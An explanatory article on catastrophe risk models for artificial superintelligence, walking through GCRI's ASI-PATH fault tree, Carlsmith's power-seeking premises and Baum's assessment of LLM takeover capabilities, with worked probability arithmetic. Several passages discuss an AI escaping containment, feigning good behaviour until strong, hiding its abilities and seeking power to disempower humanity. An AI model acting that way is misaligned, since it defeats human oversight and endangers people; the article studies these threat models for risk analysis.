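# Will humans build superintelligence? How catastrophe risk models treat the question, and the evidence on it

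## What the question asks

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be significantly more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. Some researchers who study global catastrophes think an ASI could escape human control and do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and a few of them have made formal models of how this could happen. Each model includes a creation step, in which people build the ASI, and none of the later steps can happen without it.

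Whether humans will build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an open question, even among those who worry most about the result. Barrett and Baum (2017) set out in detail how an ASI could destroy civilisation in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, but still concluded that it is "far from certain that ASI will ever be built". Both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank whose models are among the most explicit about whether ASI will be built.

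### The terms

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass humans in all intellectual activities, and he called it the last invention humans would ever need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes Bostrom's version as a mind that far outstrips people in every field of practical importance, including creative science, social skill and wisdom.

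Later authors disagree about how broad the superiority has to be, and sometimes the same authors use different wordings. Barrett and Baum's pathways paper requires an ASI to be more intelligent than humans "in all respects". In the same year, Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, required only "a broad range of domains", and Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, required "a wide range". Newer definitions mostly fall in between. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines ASI as having superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the system could set its own goals. Definitions also differ on how intelligent the system must be. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main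 Doctrines on the Future of AI*, mention both an AI that surpasses the brightest human minds and one that meets the much higher standard of surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity.

An AI could outdo every human at science, programming, strategy and persuasion but fold laundry worse than a child. It would meet the "wide range" definition of ASI but not the stricter "all respects" one. Any AI that meets the strict definition also meets the looser one, so the probability that humans build ASI can't be higher under the strict definition. The looser definition seems to fit work on catastrophe better, since an AI's ability to do tasks like folding laundry has little to do with how dangerous it is.

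Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary even more here. *From AGI to ASI* sets the level at roughly that of the median human. Some expert surveys ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into three groups, based on efficient learning in open environments, likeness to human cognition, and economic usefulness. It also notes that some people already claim AGI has arrived. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive is actually about what the term means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that some developers now treat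 AGI as a step toward superintelligence, which they name as the goal.

A seed AI is an AI built by humans that can start improving itself or designing better successors. In the process that follows, called recursive self-improvement, each AI helps to make a more capable one. The improvement can come through better software or through more and faster hardware. An AGI could serve as the seed. The reasoning is that humans can program better AIs, so a machine as able as humans could too. Barrett and Baum's pathways paper also allows for a seed that is below human level at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research, so a world could in principle reach superintelligence without ever having a machine that people would recognise as human-level.

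Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff happens too fast for people to intervene, while a soft one leaves them significant room to do so.

An executive order signed on 29 September 2026 replaces the US government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies must use the new term in official communications, and that for now it has the same legal meaning as the old one. President Trump has since claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). An American government report on "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot rather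 than a machine that outthinks humanity.

### Four conditions

People will create an ASI only if ASI is possible, somebody tries to build it with enough resources to have a chance, nobody stops the attempt, and the attempt succeeds.

The possibility condition covers both whether physics allows recursive self-improvement to end in superintelligence and whether humans are clever enough to start the process, which they might not be even if physics allows it. Barrett and Baum cite the logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors, who argued in 2012 that it is far from certain that humans could ever create human-level AI, or that such an AI could improve itself beyond that level. Unlike everything else on the list, the physical question does not involve chance. Superintelligence is either physically possible or it isn't, so a probability here only measures how little anyone knows.

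An attempt to build ASI requires both the desire and the money. In their paper on risk analysis, Barrett and Baum suggest modelling the rate at which actors arise who would attempt ASI if they obtained sufficient resources. The money required falls whenever hardware or methods get cheaper, so the number of actors who could make a serious attempt can grow even when nobody's desires change.

Success can come in two ways, which the same paper calls "grind" and "insight", terms it takes from the forecasting researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. Grind is gradual progress through repeated use of established techniques, as when chipmakers deliver faster hardware per dollar each year. Insight is an intellectual breakthrough that brings fast change. Forecasters can extrapolate grind from past data, at least for a while, but they have much less evidence for predicting insight.

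Several measures might stop an attempt to build ASI. Review boards could reject risky projects or steer money away from them. Governments could regulate research at home and seek treaties abroad. Security agencies could secretly sabotage a project, much as the Stuxnet virus reportedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear sector. Major governments could even renounce ASI altogether, which is known as relinquishment. Barrett and Baum list drawbacks for each. Review boards can miss secret projects, regulation is unlikely to cover every country, sabotage may make its targets more determined, and relinquishment would be expensive to enforce and would forgo any good an ASI might do. Prevention also has to stop every attempt, indefinitely, because a single success is enough to produce ASI.

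### Fault trees and event trees

Risk analysts organise conditions like these in diagrams such as fault trees, which engineers have long used to assess the safety of nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome, the "top event", and works back to the events that could cause it. Logic gates show how these events combine. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one.

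The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Each one is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that others have happened.

| Condition | Probability, given that the conditions above it hold |
|---|---|
| ASI is possible | 80% |
| Someone tries with enough resources | 90% |
| The attempt would succeed if left alone | 60% |
| Nobody stops it first | 70% |

An OR gate that combines two routes to ASI can produce the 60%. In Barrett and Baum's simplest tree, humans either make an ASI directly or make a seed AI that improves itself until it becomes one. If the direct route has a 20% chance of success and the seed route 50%, and we assume for simplicity that the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance that at least one works is therefore 60%.

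The four conditions sit under an AND gate because ASI requires all of them. Multiplying their conditional probabilities gives the creation step in this example a probability of about 30% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30).

The words "given that" mean that the 60% applies only to worlds in which ASI is possible and someone is trying to build it. A forecaster who lowers that figure because ASI might be impossible, and then also multiplies it by 80%, counts the same doubt twice. In a long chain of conditions, such mistakes can make almost anything look improbable.

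A tree with catastrophe at the top requires two events. People must create an ASI, and the ASI must then cause a catastrophe. If the probability of creation is 30% and the probability of catastrophe given creation is 20%, the total risk is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. Halving the probability of creation to 15% halves the total risk to 3%. In GCRI's own model, Baum and colleagues likewise calculate the risk by multiplying six probabilities.

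Halving the chance of ASI halves the total risk only if the chance that ASI would be dangerous stays the same. If careful developers obeyed a ban and reckless ones evaded it, for example, the ban could halve the chance of ASI but double the chance that any ASI built would be dangerous, leaving the total risk unchanged.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, forward from a starting point through the possible outcomes, each with its probability. On the numbers above, there is a 20% chance that ASI is impossible, 8% that it is possible but no one seriously tries to build it, about 29% that people try and fail, 13% that someone stops an attempt that would have worked, and 30% that people build ASI. An advantage of the tree is that it separates four different outcomes without ASI.

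### Ever, by a date, and if nobody intervenes

"Will humans build superintelligence?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

The question may be whether humans will ever build superintelligence. In the example, the answer to that is 30%. Or it may be whether humans will build it by some date, such as 2040 or 2100. The probability for a given date can't exceed the probability for "ever", and it rises toward it as the date gets later. Amadori and colleagues report that some forecasters expect superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. Someone could reject those dates and still be sure that it will arrive eventually.

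Or they may be asking what will happen if nobody intervenes. That removes the last row of the table and raises the answer from 30% to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43%. So one analyst can quote 43% and another 30% without disagreeing. A campaigner for a ban may well believe that ASI is nearly certain without intervention but fairly unlikely overall, because she expects the campaign to succeed.

Confusing these last two questions can do harm. Suppose analysts report a low probability because they expect governments to intervene. If governments then decide not to intervene because the probability is low, they remove the reason it was low. To decide whether to intervene, governments need the probability without intervention as their baseline.

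### From a chance per year to a chance by 2100

For questions with a date attached, a convenient tool is the annual hazard: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Barrett and Baum mention a continuous-time relative of it, the Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at some average rate, as one way to model the creation of ASI. The yearly version takes one line. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through one year without ASI is 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and so

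P(ASI within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years. At a hazard of 2% a year, the cumulative probability over that period is 1 − 0.98^74, or about 78%. At 0.5% a year, it is about 31%. These hazards, like the 5% in the last row below, are illustrative, and none is based on evidence.

| Annual hazard | ASI by the end of 2050 | ASI by the end of 2100 |
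|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 31% |
| 2% | 38% | 78% |
| 5% | 71% | 98% |

Small yearly chances accumulate, so a person can think ASI very unlikely next year and likely within a lifetime. The chances do not simply add, though (74 × 2% would be 148%). For the same reason, halving the yearly chance reduces the total by less than half. Cutting it from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of ASI by 2100 from 78% to about 52%. To halve the chance that ASI is created by then, a policy would have to cut the yearly chance by more than half and keep it there for the whole period.

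A constant hazard also implies that the probability of ASI goes to 100% over a long enough time, which cannot be right if ASI might be impossible. Multiplying by the probability that ASI is possible fixes this. With the 80% from the earlier example and a 2% hazard, the chance of ASI by 2100 falls from 78% to 62%, and the chance that ASI is ever built levels off at 80%. Each year without ASI is then some evidence that it is impossible. If there were still no ASI by 2100, the probability that it is possible should drop from 80% to about 47%. In reality, the hazard would also change with investment, technical progress and the law.

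A risk analyst wants to estimate the probability that someone builds an ASI because money and political effort are limited, and the main ways of using them act on different parts of the tree. Relinquishment lowers the chance that anyone builds an ASI but takes a lot of both, while safety research lowers the chance that an ASI does harm once it exists. Neither helps much if ASI will almost certainly never be built. If it will be built whatever governments do, the case for putting the effort into safety research is much stronger.

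## The fault tree models of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

GCRI's main model of the problem is the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, or ASI-PATH, which comes from Barrett and Baum's pathways paper. It is a fault tree in which each event either happens or doesn't. Barrett and Baum published it without probabilities, as version 1.0, because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. By the end of 2017, they and a third author had estimated probabilities for three of the model's six main conditions, but not for the creation of a seed AI.

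### The six conditions of ASI-PATH

The model covers one type of scenario, in which humans create a seed AI that improves itself until there is at least one ASI. The ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to take over the world, and uses it in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

Catastrophe is the top event, and it has two branches under an AND gate. On one branch an ASI gains the decisive advantage, and on the other its actions are unsafe. Each branch needs three conditions:

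1. Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains a decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that an all-powerful ASI is not a catastrophe in itself. For someone who thinks it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe, so her estimate of the risk can only be higher.

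### Routes to a seed AI

The second condition has its own tree, which draws heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The tree has six routes, any one of which would satisfy the condition.

| Route | What humans would have to make |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | An AI at or above roughly human level in all respects |
| Self-improvement specialist | An AI that is below human level at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research |
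| Brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") AI | An AI based partly on the human brain |
| Other novel design | A new design that fits none of the rows above |
| Whole brain emulation | A working digital copy of an entire human brain |
| Other seed AI | Anything else |

Some of these are broken down further. For instance, AGI might come from a network or organisation of AIs rather than from a single program. A brain-inspired AI might have human patterns of thought without human motives, which could make its goals harder to keep safe.

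Whole brain emulation requires three steps, all of which must succeed. Somebody must scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a digital representation of its network of neurons, and run that representation as a simulation. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole route would have a 12.5% chance. This route needs less theoretical insight than the others and more technological capability, so it would mostly take long, steady work.

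The two catch-all rows keep the tree complete, but they stand for designs that nobody has thought of yet, so it's hard to see how anyone could estimate them.

Barrett and Baum then add review boards that could reject or defund risky projects. They do this with an influence diagram, in which arrows show how a decision changes the chance of an event. The precedent for the boards is the US health department's review of biology research that could be misused, which helps decide what the department funds and which safety procedures researchers must follow. A separate arrow runs from the boards to each route because the boards may work better on some routes than others. For example, a brain-inspired AI might need a large dedicated project, which a board could find and question, but an AI that emerged from a network like the internet would have no such project.

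How much a board achieves by closing one route depends on how likely the others are to succeed. Suppose the six routes are independent and each has a 50% chance of producing a seed AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^6, or 98.4%, and closing one route lowers it only to 96.9%. If each route has a 2% chance instead, closing one lowers the total from 11.4% to 9.6%, a reduction of about a sixth. Partial prevention therefore reduces the chance of a seed AI by a much larger proportion when that chance was low to begin with. ASI-PATH can represent this effect, but without probabilities nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

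### No single node for "ASI is built"

In ASI-PATH, the creation of an ASI spans the first two conditions and part of the third, and has no node of its own.

The third condition combines two kinds of containment. Takeoff limits stop a seed AI from improving itself, or stop its successors before they become superintelligent. If those limits fail, superintelligence containment can still keep the resulting ASI from gaining power over the world, for example by cutting it off from outside networks. Both count as successful containment, but humans have built superintelligence only in the second case.

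To get the probability of creation out of ASI-PATH, one therefore has to split the third condition:

P(ASI) = P(possible) × P(seed AI, if possible) × P(takeoff limits fail, if there is a seed AI).

Invented values of 80%, 50% and 70% give a 28% probability of an ASI. If containment of the finished ASI then fails half the time, the probability of an ASI with a decisive advantage is 14%.

Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" if superintelligence containment fails, but in the next sentence they restate this with "and". Given a seed AI, the numbers above imply a 35% chance of failure with "and". With "or", the chance is 85% if the two failures are independent. Only "and" fits the rest of the model, because an ASI that people hold securely has no decisive advantage. This gate is worth checking first when programming the tree from the text.

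Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff or a soft one, and in each case through more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum suggest that enhanced humans, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, could keep up with a soft takeoff and help limit it. Even enhanced humans would be too slow in a hard takeoff.

### A simpler tree, and a tree of dates

The tree in Barrett and Baum's book chapter does have a node for "ASI is built". In this tree, a catastrophe requires that an ASI is physically possible, that humans build one, that it gains a decisive advantage, and that its actions are unsafe. The tree divides the second condition into the two ways of building an ASI described earlier, directly or through a seed AI.

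This version leaves out the different kinds of seed AI and the takeoff limits, but it includes the possibility that companies reach superintelligence by ordinary engineering, with people doing the research throughout and no seed AI. ASI-PATH has no branch for this because it models only recursive self-improvement. The chapter's node is therefore the better top event for the question of whether humans will build ASI, and the detailed tree of seed AIs could go below it.

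The chapter also includes two event trees. One has two branches, for whether or not ASI is fundamentally possible. The other has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100, with the probability that an "insight" breakthrough occurs in that year. For the probabilities to add up to 100%, the tree must also allow for no breakthrough by 2100. Adding the probabilities for the years through 2050 gives the chance of a breakthrough by then.

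Those branches are hard to quantify. Even for grind, extrapolating a trend works better for forecasts of about a year than for forecasts of a century. Insight has no trend to extrapolate, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Barrett and Baum mention several candidates, including the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein proposed in 2013 for the arrival date of ASI.

Under a Pareto distribution, the annual hazard falls the longer ASI goes unbuilt. From the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2026, AI research has gone 70 years without producing ASI. The simplest version of the distribution then gives a 50% chance that the wait will last at least another 70 years. The hazard is about 1.4% in the first year and falls to 0.7% by 2100, and the chance of ASI by then is 51%. With a constant hazard of 1.4%, that chance would be 65%. The two assumptions give about the same hazard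 for the first year but differ by 14 percentage points on the chance of ASI by 2100, and no data exist that could show which assumption is right.

### Asking experts

Since nobody has built an ASI, large parts of any such tree have no data behind them. Barrett and Baum warn that if an analyst represents complete ignorance by spreading the probability of each condition evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives an average of 50%, the result depends on the structure of the model. Applying this method to each of ASI-PATH's six conditions, treated as independent, gives an average catastrophe risk of 1.6%, while applying it once, to the top event, gives 50%, even though the analyst knows equally little in both cases.

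That leaves expert judgment, which has a poor record on AI. Many forecasters have given a single date without saying how unsure they were. Barrett and Baum want probability distributions instead. AI experts would set out the structure of the model, such as the number and kind of major technical steps still needed, and experts in technological forecasting would supply the numbers, such as the time and money that major steps usually take. Where possible, the model should also include intermediate predictions that come true or fail early enough to be checked.

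The analyst then has to combine the experts' answers. One established method treats each opinion as a record of trials. Suppose one expert's opinion about a condition counts as 1 success in 10 trials, and another's counts as 9 in 10. Adding them gives 10 in 20, or 50%, and giving the first expert double weight lowers the result to about 37%. The analyst can set the weights by testing the experts on questions to which the analyst already knows the answers.

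But neither expert believes the answer is 50% or 37%. If one thinks today's methods can lead to ASI and the other thinks they can't, the average represents a view that both would reject. Barrett and Baum accept weighted averages when experts share roughly the same basic assumptions. Otherwise, they think it can be better to keep the experts' answers separate and show which inputs the result depends on.

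### The Bostrom–Goertzel calculation

Baum and colleagues applied the method to a dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised *Superintelligence*. They labelled the probabilities of the six conditions P1 to P6, in the order listed above, and multiplied them. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of these probabilities.

Bostrom argues that an AI might behave well until it is strong, then attack. Goertzel thinks that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to deceive people, which would make it easier to contain (P3). They also disagree about how hard it is for humans to give an AI good values (P4), and whether an AI would keep its original values or drift towards universal ones that might suit humans better (P5).

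Baum and colleagues estimated a probability from each man's arguments, then weighted the two by how convincing they found them.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: the AI fails to make its goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
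| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

The first weighted figure, for example, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Multiplying the three weighted figures gives a 25% risk of catastrophe (0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25). Bostrom's arguments alone give about 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Equal weights give 26%, so the authors' choice of weights hardly affects the result, mainly because they gave more weight to Goertzel on two conditions and to Bostrom on the third.

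Baum and colleagues made these estimates themselves; none comes from Bostrom or Goertzel. They say that they spent little effort on the figures, which are largely for illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right on each point, although both could be mistaken.

A more serious problem for anyone interested in the creation step is that Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 "without any justification". The calculation therefore treats it as certain that ASI is possible, that humans create a seed AI which improves itself, and that nothing deters the ASI. Baum and colleagues thought the first and last of these assumptions roughly right, but they described P2 as "<< 1", meaning much less than 1, and gave no figure for it.

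The effect of P2 is easy to work out, because everything else simply gets multiplied by it.

| P2: humans create a self-improving seed AI | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 51% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

Moving P2 from 0.5 to 0.01 changes the estimated risk by a factor of fifty, whereas the entire disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel changes it by a factor of five. If "much less than 1" means a tenth or below, as it usually does in mathematics, the actual estimate of the risk was 2.5% at most, and the 25% is best read as the risk if someone does create a self-improving seed AI.

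Yampolskiy, one of the three authors, now seems to be at the other extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If he means the total risk of an ASI catastrophe by this route, he must put each of the six conditions, including P2, at 99.99% or more, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. He may mean something else, such as the risk once superintelligence exists, and Axios notes that people define "doom" in different ways.

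One weakness of the table of P2 values is that it treats the later conditions as fixed, although the timing of creation affects them. In the pathways paper, Barrett and Baum cite the argument that an early seed AI would run on worse hardware, so its takeoff would be slower and easier to contain. But an early seed AI would also leave people less time to work out how to make its goals safe. A world with a low P2 by some date may therefore also have different values of P3 and P4. Forecasters seem to think that rapid progress is more dangerous on balance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expert forecasts imply a five-fold higher risk of a deadly AI catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. One reason forecasters gave was that society would have less time to adapt.

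The second weakness is that the definitions of P2 and P3 overlap. P2 covers both the creation of a seed AI and the start of its self-improvement, while P3 covers containment at any point from seed AI to ASI. If a company halts its AI in the first week of self-improvement, an analyst could count that as a lower P2, a lower P3, or, by mistake, both. The overlap causes no error while P2 is set to 1, but anyone who replaces the 1 with an estimate has to decide where P2 ends.

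### From hypothetical ASI to large language models

GCRI's early models concerned machines that did not exist and that nobody knew how to build. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, studied a kind of AI already in use. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT, and some people feared that they might take over the world.

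Baum deliberately avoided the concepts of AGI and superintelligence, since what mattered to him was takeover and not a cognitive milestone. He took seven characteristics that earlier writers, chiefly Bostrom, had thought an AI might need, and compared them with what LLMs could do. His formula is

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7),

where R is the risk, P_T the probability that the system is able to take over, and P_K the probability that a takeover catastrophe follows if it is. C1 to C6 are capabilities, and C7 is the possession of dangerous goals. He did not assign numbers to any of them. The form of P_T is unknown, and the capabilities interact, as when skill at manipulating people makes hacking easier.

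| Characteristic | Baum's findings on the LLMs of the time |
|---|---|
| C1: amplifying its own intelligence | Some success in narrow areas |
| C2: strategizing | A major weakness |
| C3: social manipulation | Real ability, including deception, limited by a tendency to invent facts |
| C4: hacking | Useful to human hackers, but far from running operations alone |
| C5: technology research | A tool for human scientists |
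| C6: economic productivity | Helpful to workers, but developers were losing money |
| C7: dangerous goals | Unresolved |

The evidence came from published experiments and news reports. On C1, one group had LLMs write a million new programming problems with solutions, then trained the LLMs on them to improve their coding. Baum took this as proof that some self-improvement was possible. He said he would worry much more if existing LLMs did most of the research at the cutting edge of LLM development. In 2024, human researchers with huge computing budgets still did that research.

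On C2, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order. One of its attempts reversed to "Survive to both need we". Baum gave this weakness a lot of weight because he thought it unlikely that anything could take over the world without being good at strategy. He concluded that the probability of LLMs being capable of takeover was low, perhaps very low. He would not put it at zero, because LLMs might have undiscovered abilities, nobody knows for sure what takeover requires, and a deceptive system might hide what it can do.

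Baum was less sure about future models. Shortages of data, money and computing power might hold them back, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, could ever reach human-level intelligence. He suspected that deep learning has fundamental limits. He sketched a curve on which the risk rises as LLMs get larger and then levels off, but he could not say how high the risk would rise or how soon it would level off.

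His main advice was to monitor the seven characteristics. If they changed significantly, governments and companies should be ready to take stronger measures, which might include a halt to further research. Until then, he thought, the evidence could not justify the harm from drastic steps such as a worldwide moratorium enforced by air strikes, which might start a nuclear war. Monitoring the characteristics can partly substitute for estimating the creation step, because they can be tested on each new model, whereas P2 is a single number about an unprecedented event and no observation short of that event can settle it.

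The two approaches measure different things, however, because a system short of superintelligence might still be able to take over, and an ASI might exist for years under effective containment. Baum also thought the characteristics on his list might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Baum's verdicts describe the generation of GPT-4, which by October 2026 is several generations old, so the comparison needs to be redone. One entry has clearly changed. Baum called the business models of LLMs "tenuous" and suggested that investors might refuse to pay for ever larger systems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), revenues from the most advanced models have since grown by over 400% in a year, and AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. These companies may still be losing money, but investors have not refused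 to pay, and Baum had expected a lack of money to be one of the limits that made an LLM catastrophe less likely.

Some expert opinion has also changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This is one person's judgment, not a measurement of any of the seven characteristics.

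### Structure without numbers

GCRI has had little capacity to update its models. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Barrett left for the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024 and remained only an adviser to GCRI, which left Baum as the only core team member. He and Baum had considered closing the institute.

Other researchers have continued this kind of modeling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of their key parameters are still in dispute.

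A tree without numbers is still useful. It shows where people disagree. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the danger of ASI, and the three points of disagreement that Baum and colleagues modelled all concern what happens after somebody has made a seed AI. The tree also shows where a measure to reduce the risk would act and which estimates are missing. If Baum and colleagues had announced a 25% risk without a tree, readers could not have seen that they had assumed a seed AI would be created.

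Formal surveys of experts, which Baum and colleagues recommended in 2017, have not yet filled the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a large Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the experts were rating harms within five years, so P2 can't be taken directly from their answers. By 2024, Baum had become wary of such surveys because there may be no experts on some questions about future AI. Counts of projects trying to build AGI, which GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists among its publications, are firmer evidence, but they bear on only one part of P2.

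The book chapter by Barrett and Baum describes how to calculate the value of knowing P2, called the expected value of perfect information. Suppose that a ban would certainly prevent ASI at a cost of 5, that a catastrophe would cost 100 on the same scale, and that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if humans create a seed AI. Suppose also that, without a ban, P2 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. The average is 0.255, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × 0.255 × 0.25, or about 6.4, and the government should choose the ban. If it could find out P2 first, it would choose the ban only when P2 was 0.5. When P2 was 0.01, it would do nothing, at an expected cost of 0.25. Its average cost would fall from 5 to about 2.6, so knowing P2 is worth about 2.4, nearly half the cost of the ban.

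The weak point in this example is the figure of 100. Barrett and Baum report published values for preventing human extinction that range from $600 trillion to infinity. If the catastrophe is extinction, the lower value implies an expected loss of about $1.5 trillion even with P2 at 0.01, enough to justify a great deal of spending. With an infinite value, any probability above zero justifies any cost, so there is no point in estimating P2.

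Barrett and Baum suggest avoiding the problem by asking only which measures reduce the risk most for a given amount of money. The answer also depends on P2, because halving P2 halves the risk that a given safety research budget removes. For an institute that compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, that could decide where the money should go.

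## Other risk models that put a number on the step

Baum and colleagues set the probability that humans create a self-improving seed AI to 1 because they had no estimate of it. Other researchers have built models that assign a value to the creation step, or at least include a parameter for it. Their values range from 0.4% to 100%, largely because they consider different kinds of AI and different time periods.

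### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate how likely AI is to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focused on what he called APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do.

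An APS system does not have to be superintelligent. A machine that is brilliant at research and strategy but mediocre at everything else would qualify, so APS systems could exist for years before anyone builds an ASI.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
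| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The first two rows make up the creation step and together have a probability of 52%. This is equivalent to a constant annual hazard of about 1.5% from 2021 to 2070. The 80% allows for the possibility that specialised tools do the valuable work and nobody gains much from machines that make their own plans.

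Both rows could be true even if nobody built an APS system, for example because a treaty stopped everyone from doing so. Carlsmith includes deployment only in the row about enormous damage, which combines the chance of deployment with the chance of misbehaviour and doesn't give them separately. The 52% is therefore closer to the probability that people have the means and incentive to build APS systems than to the probability that they build them.

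In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Even if he had raised both creation premises to 100%, his old figures for the other four would have multiplied to only 9.9%. He must therefore have raised his estimate for at least one of those four, and his 52% for creation may not have changed.

Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached totals from far below 0.1% to more than 75%. A total above 75% requires a probability above 75% for every premise, so at least one reviewer thought APS systems more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did.

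### A network of paths

Carlsmith's 65% is a single estimate for the whole technical question. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, in a 2022 report by Sam Clarke and colleagues, breaks that question into parts.

Their model concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. The machines don't have to do physical work or surpass humans. A separate part of the model covers what happens after such machines are built, including a possible takeoff.

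The model is a network in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity or a disputed claim, and arrows show which nodes affect which others. The part on creating high-level machine intelligence lists several technical approaches, including today's deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, and brain emulation. Each approach needs suitable software and a certain amount of computing power, which the network compares with the amount that falling prices and growing budgets will make available. High-level machine intelligence arrives when any one approach has both.

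ASI-PATH also has alternative routes, but a network makes it easier to show that routes share causes. If chips stop getting cheaper, every approach that depends on cheap computing becomes less likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two approaches both need cheap computing, which has a 50% chance of arriving, and that each then has a 60% chance of working. Each has a 30% chance overall. Treating them as independent would give a chance of 1 − 0.7², or 51%, that at least one works. The correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²), or 42%, because both fail if cheap computing doesn't arrive.

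Clarke and colleagues mapped the disagreements and built software that accepts other people's estimates. Their network has a more realistic structure, but like ASI-PATH, it was published without an overall probability.

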